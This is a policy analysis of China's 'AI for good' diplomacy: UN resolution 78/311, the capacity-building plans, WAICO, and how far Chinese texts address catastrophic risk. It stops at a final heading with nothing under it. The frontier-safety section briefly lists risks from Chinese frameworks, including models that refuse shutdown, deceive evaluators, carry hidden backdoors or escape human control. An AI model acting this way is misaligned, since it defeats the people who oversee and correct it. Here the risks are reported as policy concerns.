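# China's "AI for good" diplomacy: capacity-building for the Global South and frontier AI safety

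## What does "AI for good" mean to China, and what does it mean at the United Nations?

The Chinese government and the United Nations both use "AI for good" to mean artificial intelligence (AI) that serves human welfare. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, has run a summit under that name since 2017. China took up similar wording in October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced principles for governing AI worldwide. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a China-led resolution on helping developing countries acquire AI. China has since put that help at the centre of its AI diplomacy, under the slogan "AI for good and for all".

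Diplomats call such help capacity-building. It means helping a country gain the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions it needs to build, use and govern AI, whether through a course for civil servants or a data centre. The purpose is to narrow the AI divide, the gap between and within countries in the ability to develop, use and benefit from AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. By that measure China is on the favoured side of the divide, though it counts itself part of the Global South, the diplomatic group of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Others dispute that it belongs to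 this group.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. Frontier safety is the work and rules meant to prevent severe harm from those models through testing, safeguards and limits on development or release. Much of it concerns catastrophic risk, which is the chance of very large-scale harm, for example from AI-aided weapons, attacks on infrastructure, or loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A government can do a great deal of capacity-building without working on frontier safety.

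### Two Chinese phrases behind one English one

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Zhang Jun (2023), then China's ambassador to the UN, sent the text to the Secretary-General with *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* and asked for it to be circulated under five agenda items. These ranged from technology for sustainable development to the convention that bans biological weapons, so China was presenting AI as a matter of both security and development.

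In the Chinese version of the Initiative, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), the phrase behind "AI for good" is 智能向善 (*zhineng xiang shan*), roughly "intelligence turned towards the good". It appears in the third proposal, where China asks countries to respect international law, to keep terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and to be prudent about military uses. Only the last of the eleven proposals deals with poor countries' share of the technology. It concerns the 智能鸿沟, or "intelligence gap", and in it China asks for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries and for aid to developing ones.

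In the fourth proposal of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), quoted here from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English version, China says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, calls for open-source release, and opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions. In the fifth, it calls for testing according to risk level and for AI that "always remains under human control".

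In 2023, "for good" referred to purpose and restraint, and sharing was a separate item. A year later the two merged, at least in English. In September 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. The bilingual transcript of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Regular Press Conference* (2024) gives the plan's Chinese name as 人工智能能力建设普惠计划, which does not include 向善 ("for good"). The English phrases "for good" and "for all" both stand in for 普惠 (*puhui*), "benefiting all", a word about distribution.

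Translators have also rendered 智能向善 loosely. China Daily's *每日一词|加强人工智能能力建设国际合作决议* (2024), a vocabulary column for learners of English, used the phrase in summarizing China's UN resolution. Xinhua, the state news agency, translated the same principle as "promoting beneficial intelligence" in *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024) and as "promote the greater good" in *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). By July 2026, the official translation had again separated "for good" from "for all". The bilingual text of Xi's Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), translates 向上向善 as "for the positive and for good" and 普惠 as "AI for all". Xi also spoke there of forestalling loss of control.

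When a Chinese official promises "AI for good" in English, a delegate cannot tell from the words alone whether the promise is about misuse or access. In the name of the capacity-building plan, the phrase refers to access. The ambiguity need not be deliberate, since slogans rarely keep their exact meaning in translation.

### What the General Assembly agreed in July 2024

Chinese diplomats took the draft of China's resolution, 78/311, through four rounds of consultations with member states, along with bilateral talks, according to Xinhua. Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang as ambassador, introduced it on 1 July 2024 on behalf of eighteen other countries, among them Brazil, Ethiopia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Zambia, as reported in China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits*. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the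 United States, which joined at the last minute. The UN General Assembly's own record shows that it was adopted without a vote, although Xinhua's description of over 140 countries "saying yes" sounds like a vote count. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* describes China's resolution, like the earlier American one, as non-binding, so its weight is political.

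The text, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), has fifteen operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly acts. In the first, the Assembly resolves to bridge "artificial intelligence and other digital divides" between and within countries, and to step up cooperation on capacity-building. The aims are to harness AI's benefits, minimise its risks and speed progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 objectives that UN members set in 2015 to meet by 2030, such as ending poverty and improving health.

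The Assembly encourages the international community to increase financing and technical assistance (paragraph 2). It also encourages developed countries, and "those developing countries in a position to do so", to train people, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms" (paragraph 5). Including developing countries allows China to provide help as one of them. Requiring mutually agreed terms makes the paragraph much weaker, because the technology's owner must consent to any transfer. The text contains no sum, deadline or named donor.

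Most of the resolution's geopolitical content is in paragraph 6, which calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Ten days before the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, the US Treasury had proposed to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. ABC News reported that Fu told reporters China did not think US actions fostered an inclusive business environment, and asked Washington to lift its sanctions. Yet the United States had just co-sponsored the resolution, which was easier to do because paragraph 6 names no country or measure. In the preamble, the Assembly also expresses concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development, which looks like a weaker version of the Initiative's line about coercive measures.

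Paragraph 7 deals with open-source AI, which overlaps with open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them after release. In 2023 China had simply called for open-source release, but the Assembly more cautiously encourages states to weigh "the benefits and risks" when they scale up open-source AI. The same paragraph covers multilingual training data, algorithmic bias and fair competition. Correa (2024) argues in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* that paragraph 6 and the preamble's praise of open models together form a crucial element of the resolution, because open models can help developing countries build their own capacity. Carlos Correa heads the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, so his view is some evidence that the clauses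 China cared about also appealed to people outside China.

The remaining paragraphs mostly assign work to UN agencies, development banks and others. Paragraph 12 is weaker than Chinese officials made it sound. Fu said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but in this paragraph the Assembly supports a central UN role in "international development cooperation", which the UN has had for decades. In paragraph 15, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to report at its eightieth session on the challenges that developing countries face in AI capacity-building, and to make recommendations, "within existing resources", meaning with no new money.

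The resolution contains little on risk. The Assembly stresses that AI systems should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", and recognises that improper or malicious design and use "could pose potential risks and challenges". The resolution expressly excludes military AI from its scope. It does not mention catastrophic risk, loss of control, or any duty on the companies that build frontier models. It also omits human control, terrorist misuse and testing by risk level, all of which were in Xi's Initiative, though Xinhua wrote that the resolution fully embodied the Initiative's core principles. The Assembly did not call for robust frameworks against misuse and cyberattacks, although Correa credits it with doing so.

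China attributes these gaps to the resolution's narrower purpose. Fu called it complementary to the American text, which was "more general", and the Assembly reaffirms that earlier text in the preamble. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that a resolution on capacity-building contains no rules for frontier laboratories. It is a weaker defence of the gaps within capacity-building itself. Capacity includes the ability to govern AI, but the Assembly does not ask anyone, in any of the resolution's fifteen paragraphs, to help a developing country test a model or respond to an accident.

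### Whether the American text went further

The United States led UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The Assembly adopted it on 21 March 2024, also without a vote (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). China was among its 123 co-sponsors.

| Subject | 78/311, led by China | 78/265, led by the United States |
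|---|---|---|
| AI divide | Resolves to bridge it (para. 1) | Resolves to bridge it (para. 1) |
| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms (para. 5) | On mutually agreed terms (para. 4) |
| Business environment | Fair, open and non-discriminatory (para. 6) | No such clause |
| Open-source AI | Weigh benefits and risks when scaling up (para. 7) | Research its benefits and risks (para. 6) |
| Testing before deployment | No clause | Encourages it (para. 6) |
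| Reporting of incidents | No clause | Encourages reports from users and third parties (para. 6) |
| Human rights | States must respect them (para. 3) | Stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law (para. 5) |
| Military AI | Outside the scope | Outside the scope |
| Catastrophic risk, loss of control | No mention | No mention |

The two texts share much of their language, including most of their definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The March version lists "privacy preserving" among the qualities of such systems, but the July version replaces those words with a reference to "the principle of artificial intelligence for good for all".

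The American text, resolution 78/265, contains far more about managing risk. It covers testing before release, incident reporting, risk monitoring and investment in physical and system security, all of which frontier safety relies on. But it has very little about severe risk, and it does not present catastrophe as the reason for these measures. The closest passages are a line in the preamble on "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors" and a single reference to "advanced" systems in a clause on sharing information. The clause on human oversight concerns automated decisions that affect users, so it fits a loan refusal better than a system that nobody can switch off. The resolution only encourages governments and others to act, and places no obligation on developers.

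### The ITU's AI for Good

The American-led resolution also names the ITU's AI for Good in its preamble, while the Chinese-led one does not mention it, although it uses the phrase "AI for good for all".

The ITU's programme is older than China's slogan and more modest in its claims. Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026* says the programme's purpose is to apply AI to global challenges and the Sustainable Development Goals in practical ways. The ITU runs demonstrations, training and work on technical standards around an annual summit in Geneva. The seventh summit took place from 7 to 10 July 2026, with Switzerland as co-convener and some 50 UN bodies as partners. Tanner and colleagues write that its subjects included the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), testing and benchmarking, deepfakes, quantum computing and energy demand. The summit came directly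 after the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate meeting under a General Assembly mandate. The two are easy to confuse because they were held at the same venue in the same week.

In the same month, the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state or government from Estonia, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria and Singapore, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. At its first meeting, on 8 July, the Commission described its priority as the divide facing the 2.2 billion people still offline. The ITU promises in its *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* that the Commission will complement the Global Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel. The Commission is advisory and has no power to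 regulate the companies whose executives sit on it.

### The two usages side by side

China's government addresses its message about AI for good mostly to other states. Its president, foreign minister and ambassadors set out the principles, and its main instruments are intergovernmental: a General Assembly resolution, then a Group of Friends at the UN and an organisation in Shanghai. The ITU has 194 member states, but its members also include over 1,000 companies and other bodies, and its summit is open to industry, researchers and civil society.

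The topics discussed probably depend on who takes part. Before the Global Dialogue, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Respondents volunteered, so the results don't represent world opinion, and "safety" may mean anything from child protection to loss of control over AI. Still, a diplomatic campaign aimed at governments has good reason to emphasise capacity-building.

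The ITU and China also apply the word "good" to different things. For the ITU, it mainly describes an application. A tool that helps rural clinics read X-rays is good because it advances a development goal, and it makes little difference who built it. China shares that aim and cites the same goals, but adds a standard for how countries treat one another. By that standard, it also matters whether the clinic's country could have bought the chips or trained the model on the same terms as any other country. Wang Yi made this point in September 2024 when, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he warned against reducing AI to "a tool for maintaining hegemony".

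The ITU's forum says much less about power. In *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), who chaired its 2025 governance talks, want every country to take part and access to computing power to widen, but they do not ask who is withholding it. A critic of China would call this the proper tone for a technical agency. A Chinese diplomat might answer that the tone suits the countries that already have the chips, and might point to the Commission, where all the executives on Tanner and colleagues' partial list come from North American companies.

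The ITU's use of "AI for good" is somewhat more practical on safety than resolution 78/311. In their summary as chairs, which no government had to negotiate or accept, Al Mesmar and Bouverot call for audit protocols and benchmarks, and write that governing computing power and large models becomes more important as models grow more capable. Christus Liberat reported that at the end of the 2026 summit the ITU announced an Agentic AI Security Monitor, a project to help establish whether people can trust how AI agents behave. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, also used the Geneva meeting to launch an initiative asking organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

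## What has China built and delivered since the resolution?

Resolution 78/311 named no donor and set no deadline, so China had to create its own means of implementing it. China published an action plan, started an informal group at the UN, and founded a treaty organisation in Shanghai. So far it has delivered mostly meetings and short courses, alongside open-weight models that Chinese companies release for their own reasons. The larger promises date only from July 2026.

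### The Action Plan

Wang Yi launched the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan on 25 September 2024, at a meeting China and Zambia hosted in New York. Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, called it the UN's first high-level meeting on the subject. More than 80 countries and international organisations sent representatives, according to *Activity Category*, a running log by Lingua Sinica, a website that follows China's media and influence work abroad. The plan's ten points cover five areas: connecting digital infrastructure, developing and applying models, training people, building up and securing data, and keeping AI safe and controllable. The plan is China's own programme and places no obligation on anyone else.

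In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, released a second, similarly named plan. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists the plan's eight initiatives, which range from data and computing power to safety and ethics. According to Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》公布* (2026), the Commission wants to link up computing facilities, offer affordable computing services to developing countries, share general-purpose models and tools, and exchange information about cybersecurity threats.

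The computing offer could matter more than seminars, because computing power is what most countries are shortest of. But neither account gives an amount, a price or a list of recipients, so ministries can't plan around the offer.

### The Group of Friends

At the September 2024 meeting, Wang also proposed the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. A group of friends at the UN is an informal group of delegations with a common interest. It can hold meetings, run events and promote proposals, but it cannot bind its members or the countries that attend its meetings. This group, chaired by China and Zambia, first met in December 2024. More than 80 other countries attended, including the United States, Britain and France, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*.

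Chinese accounts are imprecise about when the Group began. In May 2026, when the Group was seventeen months old, Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, spoke of the two years since its establishment. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) changed this to "more than two years", which would make the Group older than the resolution it exists to carry out. A year earlier, Fu (2025), in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, had given the correct order of resolution, Action Plan and Group.

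The loose dating also affects what the Group gets credit for. By Fu's count, it had held four open meetings and organised three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives of member states by May 2026. But the first workshop in the Chinese government's series took place in Shanghai in September 2024. Ma (2024) opened it by video as deputy foreign minister with *Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance*. If Fu's three workshops include this one, Fu is crediting the Group with an event held three months before the Group existed.

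The attendance figures are hard to reconcile too. On 6 May 2025, Fu had already counted two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, with over 180 participants from more than 40 countries. Six days later, Ma opened what the ministry called the second workshop, at Tsinghua University in Beijing (*Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu*, 2025). If both of Fu's totals cover the same series, all the later events together drew fewer than twenty people. That seems unlikely. He may have been counting different events or leaving out participants who did not represent a state. Either way, at most a few hundred people took part in the first twenty months.

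The Group has done some work besides training. In April 2025 its chairs sent UN members and international organisations a questionnaire asking what they wanted from it. Fu also announced a regional workshop for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, to be held in Zhejiang province at the end of May 2026 and co-hosted by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. He announced it at a meeting of more than 120 representatives of over 50 countries and organisations. According to Fudan University, they praised the Group and hoped that it would go on to establish cooperation frameworks and adopt practical measures, which suggests that they want more than meetings.

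### The Shanghai organisation

China proposed a more formal body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), on 26 July 2025. For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. Eight more signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

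| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
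| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

TNW reported that ten African states signed on the first day. By the end of July there were 37 signatories, 13 of them African states. In October the Chinese foreign ministry was still inviting others to join.

No major Western economy is among the 37 signatories. The absences from the developing world are more notable, because WAICO is meant to represent it. India, Nigeria and Egypt had not signed by the end of July, nor had Saudi Arabia and Singapore, which had both joined China in introducing the 2024 resolution. Thailand is not among the 37 either, although Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) quotes its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, thanking China the day after the ceremony for establishing WAICO. The resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors, but WAICO could be expected to attract fewer countries, because joining an organisation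 can mean paying dues and taking a side, while co-sponsoring a resolution commits a government to very little.

The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated objectives include AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance. The most specific account of its work is *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a body of communications authorities in former Soviet states. It lists three main functions, which do not include paying for data centres: harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together, and supporting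 open-source AI.

It is unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet. Xi (2026) said in his speech at the World AI Conference (WAIC) on 17 July that it "has come into being", according to the English version, *Full text*. Three days later Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, reported only major progress in preparing to set it up (筹建), according to Xinhua's *外交部介绍2026世界人工智能大会成果和亮点* (2026). Lin's wording is probably more exact, because a treaty of this kind normally takes effect only after a certain number of signatories have ratified it. For the same reason, RCC may be premature in calling the signatories "member states".

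The summaries by CADE and RCC leave out that number, how members will vote and who will pay. The voting and funding terms would settle how much control China has. If each country has one vote and many members share the budget, the other members could outvote China even though it is the host. If China pays for most of the budget and staff, it will have a great deal of influence whatever the voting rule.

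### Promises and results

Xi made three new pledges in the same speech. China will give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. It will develop AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It will also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system.

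The pledge of 5,000 training places comes to 1,000 a year, perhaps ten times the workshop rate implied by Fu's figure of nearly 200. Delivery began quickly, with a workshop at Peking University from 7 to 12 September 2026. Legal Daily's *外交部介绍中方举办新一期人工智能能力建设研讨班情况* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, presented it as the first step in fulfilling the pledge, but gives no attendance figure. The workshop lasted six days, which may be enough to teach an official what to ask a supplier but will not produce an engineer who can train a model. Spread over more than a hundred developing countries, the pledge provides fewer than ten places a year for each.

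China's pledge of regional centres partly repeats earlier promises. Xi proposed a joint AI application centre to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc of mostly Asian states, in September 2025. China and ASEAN announced an AI innovation centre and a digital academy in January 2026, both due to open that year. Lingua Sinica records both announcements. It also lists a China–Brazil application centre agreed in July 2025, and a China–Africa summit in September 2024 at which China promised a digital technology centre and help with 20 digital projects. Anyone adding up China's promises could therefore count the same centre twice.

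MAZU is easier to check than the rest, because in five years it will be clear whether 30 countries are using it. It will be harder to tell whether its warnings reach people in time, which depends on radios, roads and local officials as much as on the forecast.

Xinhua's tally of China's contribution, in *中国为推进人工智能全球治理和国际合作贡献智慧力量* (2026), leads with more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. The models are probably the most important thing China has supplied, but the download count is a poor measure of capacity-building. One developer or automated system can download a model many times, and the total does not show how many downloads came from the Global South. Xinhua's featured user is Airbnb, the American home-rental company, which Xinhua says used Alibaba's Qwen model to cut the time to resolve customer complaints from nearly three hours to six seconds. Chinese companies would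 presumably have released these models without any UN resolution.

The government published a progress report on the Action Plan in October 2026, at a forum on global governance in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. In China News Service's *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described it as a systematic review of two years of results, practical experience and "vivid" cases. He gave no totals for people trained, money spent or projects finished. The planning agency also publishes an annual collection of success stories, with ten in the 2026 edition. Both publications are weaker as evidence because the organisations that promote the programme choose the cases.

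All the delivery figures above come from the Chinese government or its news agency, and they count events, places and downloads. An outside evaluator would want to know, for instance, how many trained officials still work on AI two years later, or how many of the 20 African projects are running and who maintains them.

### Influence and dependence

Critics worry that China's help comes with political expectations. Lingua Sinica notes that Fu based the Group's work on "fairness and inclusiveness" and "multilateralism", terms that in its reading China uses to promote state-centred rules over norms that stress individual rights. It adds that "friendship" in Communist Party diplomacy generally implies that partners are expected to accommodate China's core interests.

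Vocabulary alone is weak evidence, because many delegations at the UN talk about fairness and multilateralism. The institutions are stronger evidence. Standards influence which products a ministry can buy and what data a system records, and WAICO is supposed to harmonise them. Officials who learn about AI regulation in Beijing will help write rules at home. If those rules give the state wide access to data, the citizens it watches have the most to lose, and they have no seat in an organisation of governments. A media forum that China and ASEAN held in Luoyang in May 2025 shows how this could work. Officials and media professionals discussed AI in journalism together with what the organisers called combating fake news, a phrase that can cover both correction and censorship. Lingua Sinica cites no government that changed its law after such an event, so for now this is an argument about where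 the programme could lead.

Another objection is that WAICO duplicates the UN. Since 2025 the UN has had its own scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI, and a small foreign ministry may have only one or two people to cover all this. A separate organisation in Shanghai competes for their time, and would let China take a proposal there if it failed in New York or Geneva. China answers that it supports the UN's central role, and Fu urged the Group of Friends to help advance both the panel and the Dialogue. Guterres's presence at the signing suggests he did not regard WAICO as hostile. Analysts cited by TNW describe WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the G7 process and the EU's AI Act. Most WAICO signatories had no say in either, so complaints about fragmentation carry less weight with them.

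Dependence is the hardest of these problems for China to answer. A country that runs its hospitals or weather warnings on Chinese systems may need Chinese engineers and companies to repair and update them, and Chinese goodwill to keep them running. The supplier could also see sensitive data, or raise the price once switching has become too expensive. Guterres (2025) raised a similar concern, without singling out China, in *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案*, a report on ways to finance capacity-building. He warned that countries without targeted help risk becoming mere consumers of AI designed elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it. Anutin said much the same in Shanghai.

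The Chinese government accepts the premise and says its programme is the remedy. Guo said in October that every country has the right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development" and to find a path that suits its own conditions, as quoted in Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). He called for respect for digital sovereignty, meaning each state's authority over its own data and technology. According to Guo, the progress report treats access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal.

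How convincing this reply is depends on what China supplies. If a university in Lusaka downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, nobody in Beijing can switch it off, though such models carry other risks. But if the university relies on a computing service in a Chinese data centre, the operator can suspend it. Xi's application centres and MAZU fall somewhere in between, and much depends on what the contracts say about where the data is stored, who holds the administrator's password, and whether local staff can run the system alone. The pledges also focus more on using AI than on building it, which fits the starting point in the progress report better than the goal.

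Dependence on China also has to be compared with the alternatives. Few developing countries can build advanced models from scratch, so they often have to choose between Chinese and American suppliers or use both. American companies can also withdraw a service, and Washington has used export controls and investment rules to limit who gets American technology. Having a second supplier gives a country some bargaining power if it can still switch between suppliers, which is a good reason to accept Chinese help but not to rely on it exclusively.

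WAICO may also matter less than either side expects. Much of what China has promised already exists or was planned through bilateral deals and regional blocs, and the organisation could become mainly a common label for them. In that case, critics' fear of a rival system of global rules would be exaggerated, and so would Xi's description of WAICO as a milestone in the history of AI. The risk of dependence would remain, because it comes from the individual contracts.

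Low-cost models, training and better storm warnings are useful to poor countries whatever the donor's motives, and that is enough to explain why governments keep signing. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, credited China's initiatives with strengthening AI capacity in developing countries, although he was a guest at China's conference and Xinhua chose the quotation. An Asian diplomat with less reason to flatter China told Reuters that it "has been making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity-building and portrays itself as speaking up for countries that the AI race is leaving behind.

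## How far does China's framing address catastrophic risk?

China's international texts on AI have become more specific about severe risk since 2025, but none of them sets a point at which a developer must stop. Chinese regulators and companies have gone further at home. Little of that work has reached the developing countries that use Chinese models.

A text can address severe risk by naming it, giving someone a duty, setting a threshold (a level of capability or danger at which a developer must hold back or add safeguards), or providing for a check by someone other than the developer. Resolution 78/311 did very little of this.

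### The international texts, 2025 to 2026

China published its thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Point 10 calls for timely risk assessment, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats, and research to make models easier to interpret. Frontier safety needs all of these. But the point mentions only misuse, data security and unspecified "risks and threats", and it repeatedly says "we need to" without specifying who should act. Point 9 is more definite. It says public bodies should regularly assess the safety of the AI they use in health care, schools and transport. That would help with a faulty diagnostic tool, but it would not cover a dangerous model before its release.

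A year later, Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also said governments should keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi did not specify a threshold or name a body to do the monitoring.

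In the same passage Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named no government, but Chinese officials regularly make the same complaint about American limits on chips and investment. This position also restricts what China can accept as a safety measure, because limiting who gets the most powerful chips is one of the few ways to slow a dangerous project from outside. China's defenders reasonably reply that such limits can also hamper safety work. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) lists safety evaluation among the uses for which Chinese laboratories lack advanced chips.

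The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), the host's summary of the conference, is the most specific of the three texts. Point 7 mostly repeats Xi. In point 8, the chair warns that frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asks "global leading AI enterprises" to be prudent in research, build guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. This makes clear who should act, but each company can decide for itself which guardrails are "necessary". Under point 9, AI agents should have defined limits on their authority and leave a trace of what they do. Point 10 covers terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and includes a call for global crisis management.

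| Text | Severe risk named | Who should act | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Misuse, in general terms | Mostly unspecified; public bodies for the AI they use | None | Calls for a testing system, with no body to run it |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Loss of control, malicious use | All countries together | None | Calls for monitoring and early warning, with no body to run them |
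| Chair's Statement, July 2026 | Threats to critical infrastructure, terrorist misuse | Leading AI companies, for frontier models | None | Calls for tracing of agents and emergency mechanisms, with no inspector |

### What "controllable" means

Chinese officials have asked for "controllable" AI (可控, *kekong*) for years. Arcesati says the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks Xi's phrase "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) is instead best understood as the risk that AI systems themselves go wrong.

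All of these concerns appear in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the main Chinese guideline on AI risk. TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity, and it works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Its list of risks includes:

- attackers who trick a model into producing illegal information, which in China includes banned political content;
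- stolen model weights and hidden backdoors;
- "certain countries" that use export controls to cut off chips and software;
- models that refuse a user's instruction to shut down.

When China promises "controllable" AI, a foreign ministry therefore has to ask which kind of control it means. A system could filter political speech very well and run entirely on Chinese chips without anyone having tested whether it deceives its operators. Arcesati also points to an essay, published in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before Xi's speech, that uses the term even more broadly to mean preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI.

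### What Chinese leaders believe

Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about alignment, that a capable system may pursue goals its makers did not intend, though she sees one possible sign of this concern in Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, is more impressed. In the same DigiChina forum, she writes that leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech, and that its new prominence signals "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". In her view, severe risk seemed remote while Chinese models lagged, but now that they are near the frontier, China needs to engage with other countries' concerns if it wants to lead. She leaves open whether the change is opportunistic.

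The phrase "inherent and secondary" is regulators' vocabulary and covers many kinds of risk. Xi may have had any of them in mind, so the phrase settles less than either reading suggests. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), explains that the first version of the framework, in 2024, dealt with inherent risks and the second, in 2025, added secondary ones. In version 3.0, the "inherent" category includes models that deceive evaluators, as well as hallucinations, biased data and blocked chip imports. The "secondary" category includes systems escaping human control.

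Other evidence is mixed. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned at the 2025 conference that self-improving systems could escape control, according to the *World AI Conference Recap* by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. A few months later, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the same danger but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to arise soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A speaker on ChinaTalk's May 2026 podcast *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the government had put safety up for discussion but had not reached a decision.

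In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed American AI leaders' calls to slow frontier development as "fearmongering". This was less of a rejection of the risk than it sounds, because the ministry was responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive that also described a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes (Lim 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). The same month, Washington announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and open a channel for reporting incidents (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*), but neither government agreed to slow development.

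Lu's account fits these events better, at least in describing what officials now pay attention to. But Arcesati's doubt still applies to what they would give up for safety, since no Chinese leader has yet accepted a limit on development.

### Rules and tests at home

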